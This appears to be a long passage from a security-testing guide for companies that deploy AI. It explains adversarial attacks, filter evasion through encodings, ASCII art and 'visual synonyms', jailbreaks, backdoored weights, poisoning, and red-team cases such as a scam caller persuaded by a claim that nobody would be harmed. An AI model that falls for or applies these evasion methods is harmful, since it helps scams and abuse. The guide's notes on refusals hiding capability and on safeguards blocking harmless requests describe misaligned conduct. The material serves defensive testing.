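The attacker needs to query the model. Precise confidence scores help, but some versions of the attack work with labels alone. The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. For a hiring model, it might reveal that someone applied for a job without their employer's knowledge. For the retailer's fraud detector, it would reveal that someone once shopped there, which is rarely worth much effort to find out.

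Model inversion starts without the record and tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. The attacker begins with a blank or random input and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's confidence in one class. The result is a typical member of that class. It isn't normally a copy of any training example, but in face recognition each class may be one person, so a typical member is a likeness of that person. In a malware classifier, the same procedure would produce something that looks like generic malware. A related attack, attribute inference, fills in a missing sensitive detail about someone when the attacker knows the rest of their record. (Extraction of training text from language models is a different problem and comes up with generative models.)

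Differential privacy offers the strongest protection against membership inference. It adds noise during training and puts a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one record. The limit can be loose in practice because a tighter one makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model extraction. Systems trained on health, biometric or criminal records are the obvious candidates for privacy tests.

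### What real attackers do

Most of these attacks come from research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for them in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector compares logos, page layouts and login forms, and sends pages it marks as uncertain to an analyst. In July 2022, it marked 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most common targets as uncertain. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

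The tricks were simple, and none required computing a gradient. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Sixteen left out the company name and 13 had no logo. Other tricks included stretching the logo and misspelling "password". Some pages used several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text recognition for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks trouble a real detector, but weaker evidence about sophisticated ones. The detector had sent all 100 pages to analysts, so they hadn't necessarily got past it. A page that fooled it completely, as a gradient attack aims to do, would have received a confident "safe" score and never entered the sample. The researchers say they can't prove how attackers made a given page, but they find simple methods more likely because those methods work and cost less.

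Other records also contain few advanced attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are probably too low, because people who report incidents may well use other words. MITRE ATLAS includes cases in which security researchers evaded malware detectors from Cylance and Palo Alto Networks, but Vassilev and colleagues classify these as demonstrations.

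Fraudsters attack face-recognition systems for money, using whatever tools they have. ID.me, the identity-verification company that the IRS uses, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of others, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences through the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure covers only the attempts that ID.me noticed, and it doesn't show how many succeeded.

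Simple attacks don't always work. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors. The realistic ones reduced detection performance by 3 to 10%, and some detectors fully resisted the most realistic attacks. A drop of that size could still be profitable for a phisher who sends out thousands of pages.

An attack that uses few queries can still take considerable skill and time. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, but the winners were two specialists who spread their work over six weeks, while the other team seems to have automated most of its work with a script. Contestants also saw each detector's probability score,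 whereas a phisher checking a page against the commercial detector would have to buy the product, put the page online and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

Evading a model may achieve little if the model is only one of several checks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook looks for spam in four stages. It checks whether the activity comes from a script, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether the account behaves like a spammer's, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which stage blocked them. Testing the content classifier alone would overstate what a spammer can do.

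Two newer papers consider whether gradient-based attacks reflect what real attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers of network intrusion detection systems have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it, and that blind changes to traffic are the practical threat. It relies on earlier work led by Apruzzese for the absence of real cases, so it isn't independent evidence on that point. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks its target with gradients and responds to the objection that criminals wouldn't by assuming they would search in much the same way, making random changes and keeping the best. If so, a gradient mainly saves time, and a test that uses one can still find weaknesses that matter. That assumption seems reasonable for malware, where an author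 can try many versions of a file at home, but less so for a checkout.

### How much access outsiders have

Practitioners have long given these attacks low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five surveys from 2020 to 2022. In one, Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued on economic grounds that there was little reason to start with this attack when many more common ones already bypass detection. Low concern doesn't prove that the risk is low, though, and in another survey some developers said they had never thought about securing their models.

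For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems about what access outsiders have to these systems. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and compared the answers with the access that published attacks assume.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of surveyed systems that allow it |
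|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | To submit inputs and inspect the model | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | To submit inputs, usually with visible outputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | To reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | To reach the training data and submit inputs later | 4.7% |
| Model extraction | To submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | To submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

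These are the shares of systems that give third parties access an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The true shares may be higher, because about a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the access questions. The survey also doesn't count access by employees or clients.

The 6.6% for poisoning probably understates the risk. Many organisations whose final dataset is closed to outsiders still collect some of it from public sources, where anyone might tamper with it first. Also, 48.1% of the participants adapt someone else's model, so an attacker could poison that model without altering their data.

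Only 4.8% of participants allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range needed in most of the compared black-box evasion papers that had a definite query count. About 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. An organisation should test a model that allows unlimited free queries with the automated attacks from the research literature. For a model that allows only a handful, it should use a tester who knows the subject and guesses well.

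### Harm without an attacker

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that can cause harm without an attacker. A team that used only this taxonomy to set its scope would miss some of the most common ways traditional models harm people.

A model can have a low overall error rate and still make biased decisions. Suppose the fraud detector scores 10,000 honest payments, of which 500 come from customers who recently moved to the country and have short credit histories. It wrongly holds 5% of their payments and 0.8% of everyone else's. That is 25 and 76 mistakes, or about 1% of all the honest payments, which may look fine in a monthly report. But the newcomers' payments are about six times as likely to be held. Similar bias in a hiring model can do more damage, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. Vassilev and colleagues note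 a trade-off between robustness and fairness, so defences against evasion can make the bias worse.

Drift is a change in the data after training that makes a model less accurate. In the phishing study, the researchers viewed 4,600 uncertain pages and discarded about 4,500 because they looked unlike anything in the training data and showed no sign of evasion. For instance, a company had adopted a new logo, or a site such as Netflix kept changing its background. In that sample, ordinary change confused the detector far more often than evasion did. The retailer might have the same problem in December, when honest customers place large orders to new addresses. Frequent retraining helps, but it also gives attackers more chances to poison the training data.

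In a feedback loop, a model's decisions affect the data that later train it. For example, a retailer might receive 10,000 payments from each of two districts, with fraud in 2% of the payments from each. An old model leads staff to check 1,000 payments from the first district and 100 from the second, so they find about 20 frauds in the first and 2 in the second. If the retailer labels every unchecked payment as honest, the new training data shows ten times as much fraud in the first district. The next model then sends even more of the first district's payments for checking. Complaints from cardholders and checks on a random sample from both districts would each correct some of this.

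In NIST's draft example, the screening model updates after interviews and hires. An applicant whom it wrongly rejects never gets an interview, so the mistake never reaches the training data, and hiring has no equivalent of the cardholder's complaint to reveal it. The maintenance model has a milder form of this problem, because when engineers replace a part based on a forecast, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

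To find these harms, testers need to act as ordinary applicants or customers, though a bias audit or routine monitoring will sometimes find them more cheaply. A model that makes decisions about people can be a high priority even if no outsider has a reason to attack it.

### Safety filters around generative products

The safety filters around generative products are often traditional classifiers, so the same formula for evasion applies to them. A typical filter scores a user's message or the model's reply for a category such as violence or self-harm, and the product blocks text that scores above a threshold. The input x is a forbidden request, y is the label "harmful", and the attacker looks for a rewording that raises the filter's loss until the request passes.

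The attacker can only reword the request in ways that pass the filter and still let the generative model understand it and give a useful answer. Random characters might pass the filter but produce no useful answer. The attacker looks for text that the filter and the generative model interpret differently. Encoded text might work, because a large model can often read base64 while a small classifier may have been trained on hardly any. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar example in which a chatbot refused a forbidden word in plain text but accepted it when it was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The failure there was in the chatbot's own training rather than in a separate filter, but it involved a similar mismatch in interpretation.

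Image filters can fail at a step before classification. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes a picture for an object-recognition model. The resized picture showed something different from the original, and the model correctly labelled the resized version. A filter that checks shrunken copies of uploaded photos could therefore approve an original that no person has seen.

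A public chatbot also gives attackers much better feedback than a checkout does. They see a refusal within seconds, can usually try again for free, and don't have to risk a stolen card. This feedback can be hard to interpret, though, because they often can't tell whether a refusal came from the input filter, the model or the output filter. The retailer's own testers can see each part's decision separately, so they should learn more than an outsider would from the same number of attempts.

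Attackers can also poison the data a filter learns from. If a filter retrains on users' reports, a group could report harmless messages until the filter blocks them, or leave a new insult unreported. Researchers have also planted hidden triggers in models that detect toxic comments, and a company that downloads such a model could unknowingly install a trigger with it. Some newer filters are language models with instructions to classify text. They can still miss reworded requests, and a user may be able to give them instructions too.

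Filters also fail without an attacker. If a self-harm filter blocks a message from a customer in distress, the customer may get a stock refusal. The filter may also miss slang that appeared after it was trained.

Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on the protections against misuse as a new area of high-stakes risk. A filter therefore needs its own entry in the programme's inventory, even when it came bundled with a chatbot. If the retailer uses one filter for its chatbot, product reviews and advertising tool, a single rewording that evades it may work in all three. A team that tested only the chatbot might record the failure as a problem with the chatbot's model.

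## Threats from generative models before they are built into a product

Companies put filters around generative models because these models can harm people who have never used them. The retailer's fraud detector is usually the target of an attack. An image generator can also be a target, but people can use it to hurt others as well. For example, someone could make a fake nude of a colleague without damaging the model or the retailer's network.

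Evasion succeeds when a model makes a mistake, whereas someone who asks a language model to help write malware needs the model to be right, since malware that doesn't run is useless. A more capable model is therefore more useful to people who want to misuse it, unless its developer also improves the safeguards.

Some harms can occur without anyone misusing the model. The image generator might give a marketing assistant a stereotype when she asks for an ordinary office scene, or reproduce a stranger's photo from its training data. Testers can look for these harms in the model itself, before the retailer builds its advertising tool.

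### Jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak bypasses that training. The user might disguise the request, present it as fiction, or build up to it over several messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that researchers compute with gradients.

Safety training makes unwanted outputs less likely but not impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Developers can realistically aim to make jailbreaks harder, but not to eliminate them.

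The training may also protect one kind of input better than another. Microsoft's red team tested a vision language model, which takes a picture and some text and replies in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when testers overlaid the instructions on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each happened, but the case is a good reason to test every type of input a model accepts. Developers now do some of this testing themselves, and OpenAI runs tests that combine forbidden text with images.

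Safety training does sometimes carry over to other languages. The same team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the later stage of training, which includes safety training, only in English, yet refusals held up surprisingly well in the other three languages. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

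In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that jailbreaking most models took few resources. System cards, in which developers publish their safety tests of a model, suggest that this is now out of date for the strongest hosted models, at least in the areas their developers guard most closely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or almost 23 years on a single chip. The search had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders don't have. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacking software, and OpenAI added defences against them.

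Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks but found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria were demanding, because OpenAI considered how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and whether the model could still do the work well afterwards. A trick that produced one abusive message would probably not have counted. The result therefore gives the retailer some reassurance about cyberattacks, but much less about offensive adverts.

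### Scams, abusive images and stereotypes

Microsoft's testers built their automated scam caller from parts that anyone could get. They got the language model to accept the scam just by telling it that nobody would be harmed. The speech software was also readily available and let them control the tone of voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the caller as a proof of concept and don't report how many people it would fool.

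This matters a great deal to the model's developer but less to the retailer, because a scammer can open an account with the same developer and does not need the retailer's systems. The risk becomes the retailer's problem if its product gives the scammer something extra, such as free anonymous access or messages that come from the retailer's address. A deployer can use this test to remove much general misuse from its own list.

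Abusive imagery is harder to dismiss, because the picture may show the retailer's own customers or staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers got past the defences of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators with "visual synonyms", which describe one thing that looks like another. A prompt for a violent image, for example, could ask for ketchup instead of blood. The testers used the method to get sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Later testing of DALL-E 3 also found gaps in the defences against self-harm images and pictures that could spread misinformation.

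In many countries it's a crime to create an image of child abuse, even for a test. After taking legal advice, a team can instead send test requests to the filter with the image generator switched off.

Bias requires a different sort of test because a single picture is not enough to establish it. One image of a female secretary is unremarkable, so Microsoft's team sent each of its office prompts to the image generator 50 times. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four of the pictures but not the counts. Their case therefore shows how to test for bias, but not how biased that model was.

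A team that copies the method has to decide beforehand what result would worry it. If 45 of 50 secretaries are women, the split is far from even but might be close to that of the actual workforce. The retailer could reasonably want more variety than that in an advertising tool.

### Memorised training data and poisoned weights

Generative models sometimes memorize pieces of their training data and can reproduce them. An attacker can use this to recover an actual email or phone number, whereas model inversion, the comparable attack on traditional models, produces a typical example of a class.

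A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(w₁…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

An attacker might type the beginning of a customer's record to get the model to produce the next 50 tokens. If the model has memorised the record and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If it has not memorised the record, then even at 0.5 for each correct token, the probability is only about one in 10¹⁵. A long exact match with a private record is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

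A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. An attacker who doesn't know how a record begins can generate a lot of text and look for passages that the model produces with unusual confidence. Image generators can also memorise and reproduce pictures, including photos of real people. The retailer can't check a rented model thoroughly for memorised data, because it doesn't know what the developer trained the model on.

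Poisoned weights threaten anyone who downloads a model. An attacker who alters the weights (the model's learned parameters) can plant a backdoor like those in traditional models. For example, a model that writes code might work normally until a request mentions a certain company, and then write code with a security hole.

Red-teaming is a poor way to find such a backdoor. If the trigger could be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities. It's more useful to check where the model file came from. A deployer can download it from the developer's own page and compare its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one the developer published. This detects a file that someone altered after the developer published it, but not a model whose training data was poisoned.

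### How developers choose what to test

Even large developers have to choose which risks to test. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal staff usually make the first choice because they see the early results and know what the model is supposed to be good at. They consider where its abilities have probably grown, which content rules earlier models broke, and how people will use the new one. Ideally, each area then gets a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the retailer's image generator, one hypothesis might be that an employee with access to the tool will make a sexualised picture of a customer.

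Red-teaming priorities depend on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more. Outside experts can then add to these priorities or make them more specific.

OpenAI also has to decide which version to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but some findings will be obsolete by release. A later version shows which harmful requests still get past the safeguards. Only the released product includes every safeguard, such as action against abusive accounts, and by then the public is already using it.

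Outside testers have found problems that seem hard to predict from a list. GPT-4o, which can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built an automated test that checks whether the model keeps to its approved voices. It also automated tests for the gaps testers found in DALL-E 3. GPT-4 wrote more prompts like the testers', and a classifier checked whether the language model that handles prompts before the image generator refused them or rewrote them safely.

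Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of red-teaming is expensive and that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. The retailer can still ask OpenAI's question about who might harm whom, which costs nothing.

### Thresholds and results in 2026

For the most serious harms, the leading developers set thresholds in advance and publish how each new model scored. OpenAI has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the evaluations under the company's scaling policy, which cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also publishes cybersecurity results.

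In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI checks for this level with four tests on problems in laboratory work, and it based the thresholds on how well human experts did.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
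| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says studies in real laboratories could still change the conclusion. The next level, Critical, includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra fell short on all four Critical tests. On one, which asked for predictions about altered virus shells, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

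Anthropic uses different levels, with CB-1 covering help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covering help with new ones. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it hadn't reached CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, pointed out that it relied heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. A deployer is very unlikely to be able to repeat those evaluations.

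In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser to attack and didn't guide its research. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours it succeeded against the official release. Starting from limited access, it also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

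An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different targets, and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that "Critical" doesn't mean Astra can break into anything.

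### When a model is too weak to need a test

Bullwinkel and colleagues call a model "capability constrained" when it lacks an ability that an attack depends on. The small model that can't read base64 is one example. By the same reasoning, they say, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biology may not need to be tested for whether it helps with biological weapons.

In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. A weaker model can therefore be safer even if its developer didn't intend it.

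This saves a lot of work, and the reasoning is right as long as the model really lacks the ability. But a model that refuses to answer questions can look incapable of answering them, and so too weak to worry about. Astra answered 38 of the 60 hands-on questions correctly (63.3%), which is below the threshold of 48. OpenAI's adjustment adds another 16 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer, bringing the total to 54. If Astra could have answered just 10 of those 16 correctly, its real ability was at the threshold.

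Models also change quickly. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's testers had already found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could encode and decode text in variants of base64. In 2026, the hazardous subjects changed from one release to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 challenges that involved breaking out of restricted software environments, and Astra solved ten.

Smaller models are improving too. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic also thought, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 would give would-be weapon makers only limited help. Anthropic treated Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 at release and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5, so a deployer would have been wrong to apply the Sonnet 5 assessment to it because of the shared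 name.

But progress isn't uniform. Astra and its predecessor scored almost the same on the virus-shell test (0.528 and 0.529), and Astra did slightly worse on a retired DNA-design test. A new version is a reason to check whether a constraint still holds, but it doesn't prove that the constraint has gone.

The other problem is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound and says that fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more ability than its tests showed. Fine-tuning might add knowledge the model lacked, as when a chemicals company trains a small model on its internal documents, or remove refusals that had hidden an ability.

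The idea still works well for encodings, because a tester can ask the model to decode a dozen harmless sentences in a few minutes and record the result with the exact version number. For hazardous subjects, a deployer should rely on the developer's results for that version and be suspicious of any low score that might come from refusals.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Astra and the Claude models are hosted, so customers send requests to servers that the supplier controls. People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

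Hosting a model gives its developer several more ways to prevent misuse. With Astra, OpenAI uses one system to spot messages about biology or cyberattacks and another to block dangerous answers. It can also make the model stricter for suspicious accounts or ban them. Verified security professionals get wider access. With that access, Astra completed 92% of a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept attacks on software, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards, which restrict an ability the model already has.

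None of those controls apply to a downloaded copy. Its user can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can watch for misuse | The developer, across all accounts | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can remove the refusals | Normally only the developer | Anyone with the weights and some training skill |
| What happens after someone finds a flaw | The developer can fix it for every user | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain in use |
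| What a deployer can test | What the supplier's interface and terms allow | Everything, including white-box attacks |
| When the version changes | When the supplier decides | When the deployer decides |

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies after release, so it should first test what the model can do with its refusals removed. For some of its biology tests on Astra, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the released model would refuse. Such tests show the worst case for a hosted model, but they fairly represent what some users of an open-weight model will have.

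Attackers seem to use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, though the evidence is second-hand. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use these models. The article doesn't report how common these attackers are.

If the retailer chose an open-weight model, scammers wouldn't gain any new capabilities, because they can download the model themselves. But nobody else would be watching for misuse of the retailer's product, so the retailer would have to provide its own filters and monitoring. An advantage is that the model would stay the same until the retailer changed it, so test results would stay valid for longer. If the retailer published its own fine-tuned weights, it would be unable to recall them, just as the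 original developer can't recall the weights it released.

### What a deployer can reuse and what it must test again

A deployer should normally rely on the developer's tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The retailer has no virologists and can't get a helpful-only version of a hosted model. It also can't easily automate the testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge whether a reply contained hate speech but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team needed experts.

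Independent test results can help when choosing between models. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which cover business concerns such as data protection, content safety and bias (Gray Swan, 2026). The company also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control. The scores could help the retailer reject a weak model, but they don't measure how a model will behave with the retailer's own instructions and data.

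A deployer should check which version of a model a published result applies to before relying on it. OpenAI added information about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September 2026. Fifteen days later it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update. Published scores can also change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the tests wrongly.

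It's just as important to check which safeguards were in place. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It dealt with both largely through the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model, on its own chat service, claude.ai. A deployer that writes its own system prompt shouldn't assume it has the same protection, so it needs to test these subjects even though Anthropic already has.

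Fine-tuning calls for the most retesting. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and others, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* If the retailer fine-tunes its image generator on photos from old advertising campaigns, it can't assume that the model will still refuse the requests it refused before, even if the photos are harmless.

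The simplest approach is to send the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare:

- **Refusals.** Testers send forbidden requests through every type of input the model accepts, including text overlaid on pictures.
- **Harmless requests.** A retailer that sells swimwear needs pictures of people in swimwear. Stronger safeguards can block legitimate work, and when the research group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards, it allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for the previous model.
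- **Stereotypes.** If 30 of 50 pictures of "a person cooking" showed women before fine-tuning and 46 do afterwards, the old campaigns are the likely cause.
- **Memorised data.** Testers check whether any new picture closely matches a campaign photo, especially one with a recognisable face.

Memorisation is easier to test in a language model. If the retailer wants to fine-tune one on past customer messages, it can first add a few invented messages to the training data, each with a made-up name and a random eight-digit order number. After fine-tuning, testers type the beginning of each message and check whether the model completes it with the right number. The chance of a match by luck is one in 100 million, so even one match means that the model has probably memorised real customers' details too. The retailer should then remove those details from the training data and fine-tune the original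 model again.

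## Threats from chatbots that only converse

The simplest product a company can build on a language model is a chatbot with no tools and no access to outside documents. Suppose the retailer's customer chatbot starts out this way. It can't look up an order or issue a refund, and it answers using only the model's training and a few pages of instructions. Only the customer and the retailer can put text into it, so hidden instructions in documents aren't a concern yet, and any harm has to come through the conversation.

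### What the product adds to the model

The retailer's instructions set the chatbot's tone, give it the returns policy and list subjects to avoid. The retailer's name appears above the chat window, so customers will take the chatbot's answers as the retailer's own. The retailer also has a narrower audience than the developer, and knows roughly who its customers are and what they tend to ask.

A language model doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so the chat software sends it the whole conversation each time, including the model's own replies. A wrong or flattering reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next one. If the conversation gets too long, the software has to cut or summarise the oldest part, which may include something important the user said.

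People also rely on chatbots for things the operator never intended. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. It also cites a UK survey in which two thirds of the people who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose one rather than a dedicated app. A shop's chatbot will also get some of this use, though probably much less than ChatGPT does.

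### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Its chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said passengers couldn't claim the reduction after their trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied six days after the death. Air Canada refused, though one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

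In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

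The decision is a limited guide for other companies. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether good terms would have protected it. The airline also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't show how often generative models invent policies. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and a generative chatbot can get a policy wrong in many more ways than a scripted one.

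Here a customer caused the problem by asking an ordinary question, without attacking the chatbot. The retailer's testers can ask ordinary questions too. They might list the twenty statements that would cost the most if they were wrong, such as those about refund deadlines and warranties, then ask about each in several ways and compare the answers with the real policy. After *Moffatt*, the retailer can't safely rely on a link to the correct page to make up for a wrong answer.

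### Customers in distress

Microsoft's red team posed as users in distress in chatbot conversations that each ran over several turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many conversations the team held or how well the chatbots responded, so the case is useful mainly for its method.

The team was also writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Each guideline has a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and the possible harm to the user, graded by severity. For the retailer, one scenario could be a widow returning a birthday present she had bought for her husband. The chatbot could acceptably offer a short condolence and then explain the returns procedure, but it should not cheerfully suggest that she exchange the present for something he'd like better. Testers who do this work for days may need support, and Bullwinkel and colleagues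 advise letting them stop when they need to.

Such customers may be rare, but a large service will still have some. Peart and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the retailer's chatbot had 200,000 users a week and the rate were a tenth as high, about 30 of them would have such conversations each week.

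### Signs spread over a long conversation

Many safety tests contain one message with an obvious problem in it. To find out whether that is enough, Peart and colleagues wrote nine scenarios with three mental-health support workers from London. In each, the user sends 21 everyday messages, asking for help with tasks such as replying to a friend or cooking with whatever is in the kitchen. The user also reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them a crisis on its own. In one version, all five signs appear in the last message. In the other, one appears in every fifth message, for example when the user apologises for being slow after a bad night's sleep.

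The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and compared the last reply in each with what two of the support workers expected. Depending on the scenario, the workers expected responses ranging from gently suggesting support to dealing with the user's safety before the task.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
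|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

Both versions had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the difference. Also, only one support worker, in one scenario, thought that scattered signs deserved a weaker response. The last column uses a more lenient standard, counting replies that offered some help but less than the support workers wanted.

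The exact numbers warrant caution. The standard came from two people in one service. A Claude model graded the replies, and Claude models did best. However, one researcher checked 80 of the grades without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely. The models also ran without operator instructions. Good instructions could improve a deployed chatbot, but an instruction to discuss only returns could plausibly make it worse. The retailer can only find out how its own version performs by testing it.

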